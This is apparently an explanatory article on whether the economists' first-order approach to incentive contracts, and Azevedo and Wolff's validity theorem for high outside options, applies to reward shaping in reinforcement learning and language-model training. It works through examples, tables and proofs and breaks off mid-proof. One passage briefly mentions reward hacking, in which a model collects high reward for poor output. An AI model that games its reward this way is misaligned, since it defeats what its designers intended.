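# Does the first-order approach to incentive design remain valid for reward shaping of learned agents when their outside option is high?

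## What are the first-order approach and reward shaping?

The first-order approach is a method for designing incentive pay. Economists use it when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do a task but can see only the result. Ideally, the agent should prefer the intended action to every alternative. The first-order approach checks only that the agent gains nothing from a small change to that action, which makes the mathematics far easier but leaves large changes unchecked.

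Reward shaping comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Shaping a reward means adding to it or otherwise changing it so that the program learns faster or behaves differently. A designer who wants different behaviour is in much the same position as an employer writing a bonus plan, so results about bonus plans may apply to reward shaping.

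Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the first-order approach gives the right answer once the agent's outside option (what it gets by declining the task) is good enough. Their agent dislikes risk, can walk away, and never has to pay the principal. It is far from obvious that a trained program resembles such an agent, and to compare the two we need to state the economic model exactly.

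### The hidden-action problem

Suppose a firm hires a manager but cannot observe how hard she works. It sees only the year's profit, which depends partly on her effort and partly on luck. A fixed salary protects her from bad luck but gives her no reason to work hard. Tying her pay to profit gives her that reason, but also makes her income risky. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of that year's economics prize, attributes this tension to the parties having different interests and the firm being unable to fully observe what the manager does. If either condition were absent, a fixed salary or a simple rule about conduct would be enough. Economists call this problem moral hazard, or hidden action. It also arises in car insurance, since a fully insured driver may take less care.

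In the formal version the agent chooses an action a, a number from some interval, at a cost c(a) that rises more and more steeply. The action does not determine the output y, only the odds: f(y|a) is the probability density of output y when the agent takes action a. The principal sees y and never a, so it commits in advance to a reward scheme (contract) w(y), a payment for each possible output. Payments obey limited liability, w(y) ≥ 0: the principal can withhold pay but cannot impose a fine. The agent has initial wealth w₀ and values final wealth through a utility function u, under which each further dollar adds less than the one before. That curvature is what makes the agent risk-averse. Its expected utility is

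U(w, a) = ∫ u(w₀ + w(y)) f(y|a) dy − c(a),

or, in short, E[u(w)] − c(a). The principal cares only about the average bill,

C(w, a) = ∫ w(y) f(y|a) dy.

Suppose the principal has settled on an intended action a₀. Its task is to bring about a₀ as cheaply as possible, which means choosing w to minimise C(w, a₀) subject to two requirements:

- Participation constraint: U(w, a₀) ≥ Ū.
- Global incentive constraint: U(w, a₀) ≥ U(w, a) for every available action a.

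Here Ū is the agent's reservation utility, the value of its outside option. In practice a principal also has to choose a₀ by weighing revenue against the wage bill, but Azevedo and Wolff's theorem takes a₀ as given.

Their running example assigns dollar values to these symbols. Output has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean a and standard deviation $50,000. The agent starts with $50,000 and has logarithmic utility, and effort lowers its utility by a²/30,000, with a in thousands of dollars. At a₀ = $100,000, effort lowers utility by one third of a unit, and a guaranteed wage of about $19,800 would exactly make up for it. An agent with no better alternative would accept that wage but do as little as possible, because it would be paid the same whatever it did. The guaranteed wage therefore satisfies the participation constraint but violates the global incentive constraint, so any workable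 scheme has to let pay vary with output.

### One equation in place of infinitely many inequalities

The global incentive constraint is awkward because it contains one inequality for each alternative action, and an interval holds infinitely many. The first-order approach replaces them all with the local incentive condition:

∂U(w, a)/∂a = 0 at a = a₀.

If a₀ lies inside the interval and is the agent's best action, the agent's utility has zero slope there, so every scheme that satisfies the global constraint also satisfies the local condition. The converse does not hold, because the slope is also zero at a minimum or at a local maximum that is lower than another one.

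The relaxed problem is to minimise cost subject to the participation constraint and the local condition. It admits every scheme that the original problem admits, and others too, so its cheapest scheme costs no more than the true optimum. If that scheme also satisfies the global constraint, it solves the original problem. Otherwise, the principal has underpaid, and the agent responds with a non-local deviation, a switch to some action far from a₀, typically giving up.

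Azevedo and Wolff call the first-order approach *valid* for a given a₀ and Ū when every solution of the relaxed problem also solves the original one. Validity therefore depends on both values. For the same agent and job, the approach can fail at one reservation utility and succeed at a higher one, and their theorem uses this possibility. In slides on the paper, Azevedo and Wolff (2026) credit the simple solution to Bengt Holmström's 1978 work. They list James Mirrlees (1975), William Rogerson (1985) and Ian Jewitt (1988) among those who showed how restrictive the known conditions for validity were. Much of the theoretical literature assumed validity anyway.

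It did so because the relaxed problem has such a convenient solution: pay depends on output only through one quantity, the score. The score of an output is the rate at which its log-probability changes with the action, taken at the intended action:

s(y) = ∂ log f(y|a)/∂a at a = a₀.

It measures how far an output is evidence of more effort. For Gaussian output, log f(y|a) equals −(y − a)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, where σ is the standard deviation. Differentiating with respect to a and setting a = a₀ gives

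s(y) = (y − a₀)/σ².

In the running example, with money in thousands, σ² is 2,500. An output of 150 has a score of 50/2,500 = 0.02, so an extra $1,000 of action makes that output about 2 per cent more likely. An output of 50 has a score of −0.02, and an output of 100 has a score of 0, so it is no evidence either way. Poisson and exponential outputs also have scores that rise linearly with y. Student's t distribution produces extreme values more often than the Gaussian. Its score rises at first but then falls back towards zero, because an extremely high output is more likely to come from luck than from work.

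Probabilities add up to one whatever the agent does. Raising a therefore makes some outputs likelier and others less likely in exact balance, and the average score at a₀ is zero. This allows a useful rewriting of the local condition. Differentiating U with respect to a and dividing and multiplying by f gives

∫ u(w₀ + w(y)) s(y) f(y|a₀) dy = c′(a₀).

Since the score averages zero, the left-hand side is the covariance between the agent's utility from pay and the score. The local condition therefore requires higher pay to go with evidence of effort, just enough to offset the utility the agent loses by working a little harder. In the example, that loss is 1/150 of a unit of utility per extra $1,000 of action. A guaranteed wage has zero covariance with the score, so it gives the agent no incentive to exert effort.

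### Two meanings of reward shaping

A reinforcement learner moves through a series of states, takes an action in each, and collects rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. When rewards are rare, such as a single point for reaching the exit of a maze, the learner may take a long time to find any. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards as hints.

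Careless hints change the task. A learner that earns a little for each approach to the exit might approach and retreat for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the hints that are safe. Give each state x a number Φ(x), its potential, and for each move from x to x′ add the reward

F(x, x′) = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

The additions along any path cancel in pairs, because each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. Only the potentials of the starting and final states remain. If final states have potential zero, every policy's total shifts by the same amount, −Φ of the starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and his co-authors also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward (beyond rescaling) may change which policy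 is best.

Potential-based shaping therefore affects only how fast a program learns, though the effect can be large. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained a learner to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the ideal potential, the true value of each square. The learner found the route quickly when its initial estimates were zero, but had not settled on one after 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1. They also point out that a constant bonus per step is a special case, with the same potential everywhere, and is safe only in tasks that never end. In a task that ends, the final state's potential must be zero, so the cancellation fails and the bonus can alter the optimal policy. For example, a robot that earns a point for every step may get the most reward by never reaching its goal.

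The other kind of reward shaping is meant to change what the agent does. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal and an agent who value the same paths differently. (Markov decision processes, or MDPs, are the standard model of states, actions and rewards.) The principal may add non-negative bonuses up to a fixed total, which is 1 in the paper's first example. In that example, the agent's favourite path is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal. Another path is worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the principal. A bonus of 1 on that path makes the agent indifferent between the two, and the paper assumes the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. The principal's own favourite path is worth 6 to the agent and 5 to her, but it would need a bonus of 2, which exceeds her budget.

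This is an incentive problem in the economist's sense, with a floor at zero, and it is the only kind of shaping to which the first-order approach could apply. Potential-based shaping does not change the agent's preferences among policies, so it has no intended action to induce.

### Matching the economic terms to training

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify what should happen in every circumstance. In their example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human mover whose contract also omits vases would walk around it, because law and custom fill the gap. They also note that human agents bring their own utility functions to the job, whereas the designer gives an AI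 agent its goal. This difference matters for any use of contract theory. With an AI agent, a conflict of interest arises only when the written goal doesn't match what the designer meant. They consider such mismatches "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

If the agent has no interests of its own, it is unclear what corresponds to effort cost, which is the whole source of conflict in the hidden-action model. Two candidates appear in the literature. One is the KL penalty, common in the training of large language models, which lowers the policy's reward in proportion to the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of difference between probability distributions) of its outputs from those of a reference policy. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the penalty limits how much a model changes. The model answers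 a political question with a slanted reply 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time, and its user values these replies at 1 and 2 respectively. Using those values as rewards raises the neutral reply's share only to 23 per cent, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69 per cent.

The other candidate is computation. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models an agent that receives a share of the value of its output and pays for every token, the unit of text that a language model processes. Accuracy rises towards a ceiling as the agent uses more tokens, and the agent starts work only if its share exceeds a threshold. Reasoning models, however, may use many tokens before their accuracy rises above zero. The cost of these start-up tokens is fixed, so it does not change the best number of further tokens. The zero-slope condition can therefore hold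 at a substantial level of effort even when the agent would do better to use no tokens. If the start-up phase is moderately long, using as many tokens as it would then take to bring accuracy to about 63 per cent of its ceiling, the paper's formula implies that the agent needs roughly three times the threshold share to break even.

Who bears this cost is less clear. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, defend treating an AI agent's utility as the user's payment minus the cost of the work, but concede that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it. Their evidence is a decline in the performance of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code on complex engineering tasks. The tool's creator attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and to making medium effort the default. Both were the provider's design choices, so they show that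 a company economises on computation but are weak evidence that a trained policy has a motive to do so.

The table sets out the correspondence, with the doubtful entries left as questions.

| Economic term | Counterpart in training | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Reward designer | Close |
| Action a | The policy, or the behaviour it produces | Close, though a is one number and a policy may have billions of parameters |
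| Output y | Whatever the reward function evaluates, such as a finished answer | Close |
| Payment w(y) | Reward | Does the reward cost the designer anything? |
| Utility of payment u | None in standard training; a maximiser of expected reward is risk-neutral | Could anything else supply the curvature? |
| Effort cost c(a) | Tokens and computing time, or the KL penalty | Does the policy itself bear either one? |
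| Floor on payments | Lowest reward the scheme can give | Is the floor real if the designer can add a constant to every reward? |
| Reservation utility Ū | Value of refusing, or of staying at the reference policy | Does a policy in training have an outside option? |
| Acceptance | Attempting the task | Can the policy decline? |

### When reward is costly

The principal in the economic model looks for the cheapest scheme, which assumes that payments cost it something. In some AI settings they clearly do, and when the reward is money, minimising cost means the same as it does for a firm and its manager. Sreenivas and Larson's principal gives up part of the output's value. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) applies the hidden-action model, including its floor, to reinforcement learning and subtracts every payment from the principal's own reward. It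 criticises ordinary reward shaping for assuming control over each agent's training and overlooking the cost of interventions. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a contract, computed from data on real language models, that is meant to make a provider route a user's task to its best model. It pays 47 cents for a short answer that passes a quality check and 3 cents for a long one without a check.

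Reward is also scarce in Ben-Porat and colleagues' model because all bonuses share one budget, so a bonus at one point in the task leaves less for the others. The budget covers every bonus the principal offers, including those the agent never collects, whereas the expected payment C weights each payment by how often the agent earns it.

A bounded range is a weaker form of scarcity. Wang and colleagues confine the reward to values between 0 and some maximum B, because unbounded rewards encourage reward hacking, in which a model collects high reward for poor output. The designer in their model loses nothing by giving more reward and wants only the best behaviour that the range allows. The optimal scheme therefore gives B to every answer above a quality threshold and 0 to every answer below it. Only the gap between the best and worst reward is scarce. The level of reward doesn't matter, because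 adding the same constant to every reward leaves the trained policy in their formula unchanged.

In much of ordinary training, reward is only a number. Policy-gradient methods, a standard family of training algorithms, sample outputs from the policy and multiply each output's reward by that output's score, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters. The economist's score is the same kind of derivative, taken with respect to a single action. The policy's score also averages zero, for the reason already given. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that subtracting a constant from every reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged, and that it can make the estimates less noisy. *KL for a KL* (2026) derives the same fact for language models token by token, where the amount subtracted may depend on the text so far but not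 on the next token.

Current practice relies on this. One popular method samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that the resulting gradient estimate differs from an unbiased one only by a constant factor, which the learning rate absorbs. Adding 10 to every reward also raises the mean by 10, so the update does not change. A designer who trains this way can therefore raise all rewards by any fixed amount at no expense and with no effect on training.

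Free reward also makes the definition of validity harder to satisfy. If C is zero for every scheme, all schemes that meet the constraints cost the same, so each of them solves the relaxed problem. The first-order approach would then be valid only if *every* acceptable scheme with zero slope at a₀ made a₀ the agent's best action. This condition is easy to violate. A designer can reward very low outputs heavily, then adjust the reward for high outputs until the slope at a₀ returns to zero, so that the agent does best by giving up. In the economic problem, cost minimisation singles out one scheme, and Azevedo and Wolff's theorem is about that scheme. When reward is free, the designer needs some other reason to prefer one scheme over another.

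## Why can the local condition fail when rewards cannot go below zero?

The local condition fails when the agent's utility has a higher peak at an action other than the intended one. A floor on rewards tends to create an extra peak at low effort, because it limits how much the agent can lose by giving up.

### Mirrlees's counterexample

Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, a paper that had circulated since 1975, showed that replacing the agent's choice with its first-order condition may not give the right solution. His best-known example contains no wages and no luck, only two numbers. The principal chooses x, and the agent then chooses y. The principal wants to minimise

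(x − 2)² + (y − 1)²,

so she would ideally have x = 2 and y = 1. The agent minimises

−x exp(−(y + 1)²) − exp(−(y − 1)²).

If we remove the minus signs and have the agent maximise, its payoff is the sum of two bell-shaped hills, one of height x around y = −1 and one of height 1 around y = 1. The agent chooses the higher hill, so it picks a y close to 1, as the principal would like, when x is below 1, and a y close to −1 when x is above 1. At x = 1 the hills are equally high, with their tops at y = 0.957 and y = −0.957, so the agent's best choice jumps from 0.957 to −0.957 as x rises past 1.

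The principal would like to raise x towards 2, but once x exceeds 1 the agent no longer chooses the y she wants, and her cost rises to almost 4 or more. She therefore does best to stop at x = 1. If the agent breaks the tie in her favour, the solution is (1, 0.957), at a cost of about 1.002.

The zero-slope equation for the agent's choice simplifies to

x(1 + y) = (1 − y) exp(4y).

The points that satisfy the local condition form one continuous curve, which includes the tops of both hills and the bottom of the valley between them. At x = 1, for example, the condition holds at y = 0.957, y = 0 and y = −0.957. The relaxed problem lets the principal pick any point on the curve. The best one is about (1.99, 0.895), where her cost is only 0.011. But if she sets x = 1.99, the agent can get a payoff of 1.04 at y = 0.895 or 2.01 at y = −0.98. It chooses y = −0.98, so her cost is 3.92.

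The method also can't be repaired by listing every stationary point of the relaxed problem (every point on the curve where the principal's cost has zero slope) and crossing out those that the agent would abandon, because the true solution, (1, 0.957), is not a stationary point. Along the curve near that point, y falls by only about 0.05 for each unit by which x rises, so the principal's cost falls at a rate of about 2 per unit of x. The point is optimal only because of the jump, which the zero-slope equation leaves out. The only stationary point that the agent would not abandon is about (1.98, −0.98), where the principal's cost is nearly four times as high as at the true solution.

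In *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026) find that near the solution (1, 0.957), the curve matches the agent's true choice for x below 1 but departs from it for x above 1. The example is still a standard test for new algorithms, including the one Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Surrogate Value Function Formulation for Bilevel Optimization*.

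### Two ways to guarantee a single peak

Whether an incentive problem has this defect depends on the scheme that the relaxed problem produces, so we need its formula. Consider the payment for one particular output y. An extra dollar there costs the principal a dollar and raises the agent's utility by u′(w₀ + w(y)). Each unit of utility is worth λ to the principal because it helps to satisfy the participation constraint, plus μs(y) because it strengthens or weakens the incentive to work, depending on the sign of the score. Here λ and μ are the Lagrange multipliers, or prices, of the two constraints. Setting cost equal to benefit gives

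1/u′(w₀ + w(y)) = λ + μ s(y).

Where this equation gives a negative payment, the scheme pays zero. With logarithmic utility, 1/u′ equals wealth, so w₀ + w(y) is the larger of w₀ and λ + μs(y). With Gaussian output, the score is linear in output, so the scheme resembles a stock option, paying nothing up to a threshold and a fixed share of every dollar above it.

William Rogerson (1985) gave one set of conditions under which such a scheme leaves the agent with a single peak. He assumed that the score rises with output, which makes pay rise with output too. He also assumed that F(y|a), the probability of an output no higher than y, is convex in a. In other words, each further unit of effort reduces the risk of a result below y by less than the unit before. Write v(y) for the agent's utility from pay, u(w₀ + w(y)), and let ȳ be the highest possible output. Integrating by parts gives

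E[v] = v(ȳ) − ∫ v′(y) F(y|a) dy.

Since v′ is never negative and F is convex in a, E[v] is concave in a. Subtracting the convex effort cost keeps it concave, so it cannot have a second, higher peak, and the local condition is enough to identify the agent's best action.

This argument still works when rewards have a floor, because the pay curve can take any shape as long as pay never falls as output rises. But its assumption about F excludes many ordinary distributions. In the running example, where output is Gaussian, raising effort from $50,000 to $100,000 raises the chance of beating $150,000 from 2 to 16 per cent, and another $50,000 of effort raises it to 50 per cent. These are increasing returns, and Rogerson's condition requires diminishing ones. The same thing can happen when the reward is 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing. The expected reward is then the probability of passing,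 which may rise faster and faster as a weak agent approaches the pass mark.

Rogerson's condition holds in the few jobs where effort only changes the odds between a good lottery and a bad one. If the agent gets the good lottery with probability a, for example, F is linear in a.

Ian Jewitt (1988) assumed less about the output distribution but required more of the payment. His argument needs v to be concave in output, so that each further dollar of output brings the agent less extra utility than the one before. This holds if the score is an increasing, concave function of output and utility is a concave function of z = 1/u′. Logarithmic utility meets the second condition because it becomes log z, which is concave. More generally, utilities with constant relative risk aversion meet it if the coefficient is at least one half, the value for square-root utility.

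When v is concave, the distribution of output only has to preserve concavity, meaning that the average of any increasing, concave function of output must be concave in effort. The Gaussian meets this condition. Output is effort a plus random noise ε, so the agent's expected utility from pay is E[v(a + ε)]. Its second derivative in a is E[v″(a + ε)], which cannot be positive if v″ never is.

### What the kink does to Jewitt's argument

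With a floor, v is flat up to the kink and then rises, so it is not concave and the argument fails at its first step. Azevedo and Wolff give this explanation and credit Pierre Chaigneau, Alex Edmans and Daniel Gottlieb (2022) with explaining the issue in detail. Jewitt's theorem requires the formula for pay to hold at every output, without a floor. This requirement is easy to overlook because it is not on his list of assumptions about preferences and probabilities.

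Managers often receive stock options, and John Conlon (2009) thought it "natural to expect the first-order approach itself to fail" in such cases. Conditions like Rogerson's work for any curvature of pay, but Conlon took this as evidence that the conditions are very restrictive, not that the approach is widely applicable.

For Gaussian output it is possible to calculate how much harm the kink does. If the kink is at output k, the second derivative of the agent's utility is

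U″(a) = v′(k⁺) f(k|a) + ∫ v″(y) f(y|a) dy − c″(a),

where the integral runs over outputs above k and v′(k⁺) is the slope of v just above the kink. The kink contributes the first term, which is positive. It is large when pay starts steeply and when output is likely to fall near k. The other two terms are negative and come from the agent's risk aversion and the rising cost of effort.

When the outside option in the running example is exactly as good as zero pay for zero effort, the solution to the relaxed problem pays nothing for output up to about $86,500 and about 91 cents for each dollar above that. The table shows the three terms at two levels of effort, in units of 1/10,000.

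| Effort | Kink | Curvature of pay above the kink | Effort cost | U″(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | +1.44 | −0.67 | −0.67 | +0.10 |
| $100,000 (intended) | +1.40 | −0.80 | −0.67 | −0.07 |

At $80,000 the kink outweighs the other terms, and utility curves upwards. At the intended effort it curves very slightly downwards, so $100,000 is a local maximum. A principal who checked both the first and second derivatives there would find nothing wrong.

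### Why not remove the floor?

Allowing negative payments does not fix the problem in the running example. Without the floor, the formula would be w₀ + w(y) = λ + μs(y) at every output. The Gaussian score has no lower limit, so for any positive μ, a sufficiently bad output would leave the agent with negative wealth, for which logarithmic utility is undefined. Azevedo and Wolff point out that the relaxed problem then has no solution. The example has the shapes that Jewitt's theorem requires, but the theorem cannot be applied because it starts from a solution to the relaxed problem.

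The reason is that rare, extreme punishments are too effective. Consider a scheme that pays a flat wage unless output falls more than t standard deviations below a₀, in which case it takes almost all the agent's wealth. Let D be the resulting loss of utility. With logarithmic utility D can be as large as the principal likes, because utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Let φ and Φ be the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. A little more effort lowers the probability of punishment at the rate φ(t)/σ, so the local condition requires

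D φ(t)/σ = c′(a₀).

In the example, this gives D = 1/(3φ(t)). An agent that takes the intended action is punished with probability Φ(−t), so its expected loss is Φ(−t)/(3φ(t)). For large t, this is close to 1/(3t), which shrinks towards zero as the punishment becomes rarer and harsher.

With t = 5, the expected loss is 0.064 units of utility, and the principal has to offer a flat wage of about $24,400 to compensate the agent for this loss and for the effort. With t = 20, about $21,000 is enough. As t grows, the wage approaches $19,800, the amount that would suffice if the principal could observe effort directly, without ever reaching it. Every scheme therefore has a cheaper alternative, so none is optimal. Mirrlees discovered this too, and gave conditions under which contracts come arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome. Sofia Moroni and Jeroen Swinkels (2014) later showed that an optimal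 contract often fails to exist when some finite wage would give the agent infinitely negative utility.

These punishment schemes also deter non-local deviations. With t = 5, an agent that did nothing would face only a 0.13 per cent chance of punishment, but D is about 224,000 units, so its expected loss would be about 300 units, compared with a third of a unit saved in effort. A floor on rewards rules such schemes out, which allows an optimal scheme to exist but also removes this large expected loss from doing nothing.

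### Giving up when the outside option is poor

The agent's temptation to give up depends on how much utility it gets from the intended action, and the reservation utility sets a lower limit on that amount. A short proof shows that the first-order approach must fail when the reservation utility is at the bottom of its range. Suppose that zero effort costs nothing and that the reservation utility is u(w₀), the utility of zero pay and zero effort. Suppose also that the participation constraint binds in the relaxed problem, so the agent gets exactly u(w₀) from the intended action.

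The scheme has to pay something for some outputs, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to work. Gaussian output can take any value at any level of effort, so even an agent that does nothing has some chance of being lucky and collecting a payment. Thanks to the floor, it can never end up with less than w₀. Therefore

U(w, 0) = E[u(w₀ + w(y)) | a = 0] > u(w₀) = U(w, a₀).

Doing nothing is strictly better for the agent than the intended action, which violates the global incentive constraint. The proof requires only the zero floor on rewards, a binding participation constraint and a positive chance of undeserved reward. It does not depend on logarithmic utility or the exact form of the scheme.

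In the running example, the relaxed scheme has its kink at $86,500. Under this scheme, an agent that did nothing would receive a payment about 4 per cent of the time. That chance is worth 0.012 units of utility, the same as a certain gift of about $600. About $16,000 worth of effort would raise the agent's gain to 0.016 units. These gains are small, but they are enough to move its best action from $100,000 to $16,000, just as a small increase in x above 1 moves the agent's choice from one hill to the other in Mirrlees's example.

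In this example, the first-order approach fails at every reservation utility from u(w₀) downwards. The participation constraint binds until the outside option is as bad as losing about $4,700. Below that point, the relaxed scheme stops changing and still gives the agent less than u(w₀) for the intended action.

A principal who knows about the temptation has to pay enough to remove it. The 2025 version of Azevedo and Wolff's paper computes the resulting scheme for a similar manager, with a standard deviation of $20,000 and a principal who chooses both the intended action and the pay. When the agent's reservation utility equals the utility of zero pay, the principal asks for $177,200 of effort and pays nothing for output below $113,100. The agent's utility has two equally high peaks, one near zero effort and the other at $177,200.

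The agent is worse off with intermediate effort than with either almost no effort or the intended effort. With almost no effort, it would need luck of more than five standard deviations to earn anything, so it keeps its wealth and its leisure. At the intended effort, the kink is more than three standard deviations below average output, and the agent almost always earns something. An agent that puts in $100,000 of effort bears about a third of the cost of the intended effort but reaches the kink only about a quarter of the time, and even then usually earns little.

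In this solution, the global constraint holds the agent at $177,200. Without it, the principal would offer a cheaper scheme and the agent would give up. Azevedo and Wolff conclude that no condition on preferences and output alone can both cover an example this basic and guarantee that the first-order approach is valid at every reservation utility. A guarantee that covers this example has to exclude low reservation utilities, as their theorem does.

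## Why does a high outside option help when the agent is risk-averse?

A better outside option means the principal must give the agent more utility at the intended action. When the agent is risk-averse, the cheapest way to do this includes paying for outputs that used to earn nothing. The kink therefore moves towards lower outputs, and the agent loses more by giving up.

The reservation wage is the guaranteed payment for no effort that the agent would value as much as its outside option. In the running example, when the reservation wage is zero, the intended action gives the agent 0.016 units less utility than the low-effort peak. Numerical integration shows that raising the reservation wage to about $1,400 increases the agent's utility by 0.027 units at the intended action but by only 0.008 at the low-effort peak, because most of the extra pay goes to outputs that a nearly idle agent seldom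 produces. The intended action overtakes the low-effort peak at a reservation wage of about $1,200, and above that wage the first-order approach is valid.

Azevedo and Wolff offer this comparison of the two peaks as the intuition for their result. Their proof instead shows that the low-effort peak eventually disappears.

### How the cheapest scheme changes

The previous section found the relaxed scheme by pricing one extra dollar at a time. Working in units of utility also shows that the solution is unique. Let k be the inverse of u, so that giving the agent utility v from pay takes a payment of k(v) − w₀. Both constraints are linear in v. With prices λ and μ on them, the principal's problem separates into one small problem for each output: choose v to minimise

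k(v) − [λ + μs(y)]v.

The slope of k is 1/u′, which rises with wealth because the agent is risk-averse. The expression is therefore strictly convex in v, and its only minimum is at the payment given by the earlier formula, 1/u′(w₀ + w(y)) = λ + μs(y), or at the floor. For each λ, only one μ satisfies the local condition, because a larger μ ties pay more closely to the score and so strengthens the incentive. The relaxed schemes therefore form a one-parameter family, and a better outside option means a higher λ.

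The agent's attitude to risk determines the shape of pay above the kink. *Functional Form Derivations*, an appendix to Azevedo and Wolff's paper, gives final wealth in terms of z = λ + μs(y). Final wealth is z under logarithmic utility, z^(1/γ) under constant relative risk aversion with coefficient γ, and log(z)/α under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with coefficient α.

In the running example, λ is the agent's final wealth, in thousands of dollars, when output is exactly $100,000 and the score is zero. We can estimate μ by replacing log(λ + μs) with its tangent, log λ + μs/λ. The local condition then becomes

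(μ/λ) E[s²] = c′(a₀).

For Gaussian output E[s²] is 1/σ² = 1/2,500, and c′(a₀) is 1/150, so μ/λ is about 16.7. The kink is where λ + μs(y) = 50, which gives

y = 100 − 150(1 − 50/λ).

This puts the kink near $25,000 when λ is 100 and near −$20,000 when λ is 250. (Negative output is a loss.)

Numerical integration gives slightly different answers from the tangent formula. At λ = 100, μ/λ is 17.4 and the kink is near $28,000. The floor limits the punishment for bad results, so pay has to rise a little more steeply. At λ = 250, μ/λ is 15.0 and the kink is near −$33,000. Here the floor hardly matters, and the logarithm falls faster than its tangent at low outputs, which provides some incentive without raising μ/λ. At λ = 1,000, the kink is near −$61,000, below the −$50,000 limit that the tangent formula implies.

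| Reservation wage | λ | Kink | Chance of no pay at the intended effort | Agent's response to the relaxed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 62 | $86,500 | 39% | Cuts effort to about $16,000 |
| $1,200 | 67 | $80,000 | 34% | Indifferent between the intended effort and $20,000–30,000 |
| $18,600 | 100 | $28,000 | 8% | Works as intended |
| $120,000 | 250 | −$33,000 | 0.4% | Works as intended |

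The second derivative of the agent's utility shows when the low-effort peak disappears. At λ = 100 it is negative at almost every level of effort, but zero to within rounding at about $14,000. At λ = 250 it is clearly negative everywhere. The agent's utility therefore becomes concave at a reservation wage of nearly $19,000, well above the wage at which the first-order approach becomes valid.

### The theorem

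Azevedo and Wolff prove that this happens in general. Their theorem takes a fixed intended action a₀ inside the range of available actions, and its conditions involve four quantities.

The set of outputs with a score of at most q, where q is zero or negative, is a safe low-score region if f(y|a) is convex in a at each of those outputs, for every action the agent could take. For a typical distribution, this means that effort makes very bad results rarer, but at a diminishing rate. This condition requires diminishing returns only among the worst results, while Rogerson's requires them at every level of output.

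A Gaussian density is convex in the action a wherever output is at least one standard deviation from a. In Azevedo and Wolff's online demonstration of the running example, actions range from 0 to $180,000, so an output must be −$50,000 or lower to lie at least one standard deviation below every possible action. The highest safe cutoff is the score at −$50,000, which is −0.06.

Safe capacity measures how much incentive the principal can create with the safe region alone. It is the average of −s(y) over all outputs, counting −s(y) as zero outside the region. If the principal pays nothing in the region and a constant amount elsewhere, the incentive to work equals the capacity times the difference in utility between the two payments.

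Safe curvature limits the harm from outputs above the safe cutoff. Suppose the agent's utility from pay rises by one unit for each unit of score. Safe curvature is then the most that these outputs could add to the second derivative of the agent's expected utility, counting only those that make a positive contribution.

Safe width is the distance from the lowest possible score to the highest safe cutoff. It is infinite for Gaussian output, whose score has no lower limit.

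Write m for the smallest value of c″ over all actions, and U_R for the upper limit of the reservation utilities at which the relaxed problem has any solution. The theorem says that there is a threshold below U_R such that the first-order approach is valid at every reservation utility from the threshold up to U_R. It holds in either of two cases:

- Sufficient risk aversion: the agent's utility satisfies the two conditions below, m is positive, safe curvature is finite, and [u(∞) − u(w₀)] × capacity > c′(a₀).
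- Logarithmic utility: curvature/width < m.

Sufficient risk aversion requires two conditions, which use absolute risk aversion, A = −u″/u′, and absolute prudence, P = −u‴/u″. The first is that A/P is at least 1/3, which is equivalent to Jewitt's requirement that utility be a concave function of 1/u′. The second is that A/u′ grows without limit as wealth does, so a given proportional increase in 1/u′ eventually adds almost no utility. CARA utility satisfies both, as does constant relative risk aversion with γ above 1. Logarithmic utility, where γ equals 1, fails the second because each doubling of 1/u′ adds log 2, so it needs its own case. An extension covers γ between 0 and 1 for Gaussian, Poisson, exponential and several other common output distributions. The theorem does not cover risk-neutral agents.

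In March 2026, Azevedo and Wolff's slides still assumed that the score rises with output and that both range over the whole real line. This excluded counts of successes and any other output with a lower limit, and an earlier draft left open whether the theorem was false in such cases. The current version replaces these assumptions with the safe region, so it allows discrete and bounded outputs. It also covers utilities with an upper limit, such as CARA, for which the capacity condition is a real restriction.

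That condition can be hard to meet. Take an agent with utility −50/W, where W is final wealth in thousands of dollars. Its coefficient γ is 2, and at a wealth of $50,000 it values an extra dollar as much as the logarithmic agent does. With the output and effort cost of the running example, safe capacity is only about 0.00009. An agent that starts with $50,000 can gain only one unit of utility, even from unlimited pay, so the product of safe capacity and this gain is only 1/75 of c′(a₀). The theorem covers this agent only if its initial wealth is below about $660. The approach may well be valid for a richer agent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

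### Why the low-effort peak disappears

The proof starts by locating the kink. Let v₀ be the agent's utility from pay at an output with a score of zero. Since the score averages zero, we can subtract v₀ from v in the local condition without changing it:

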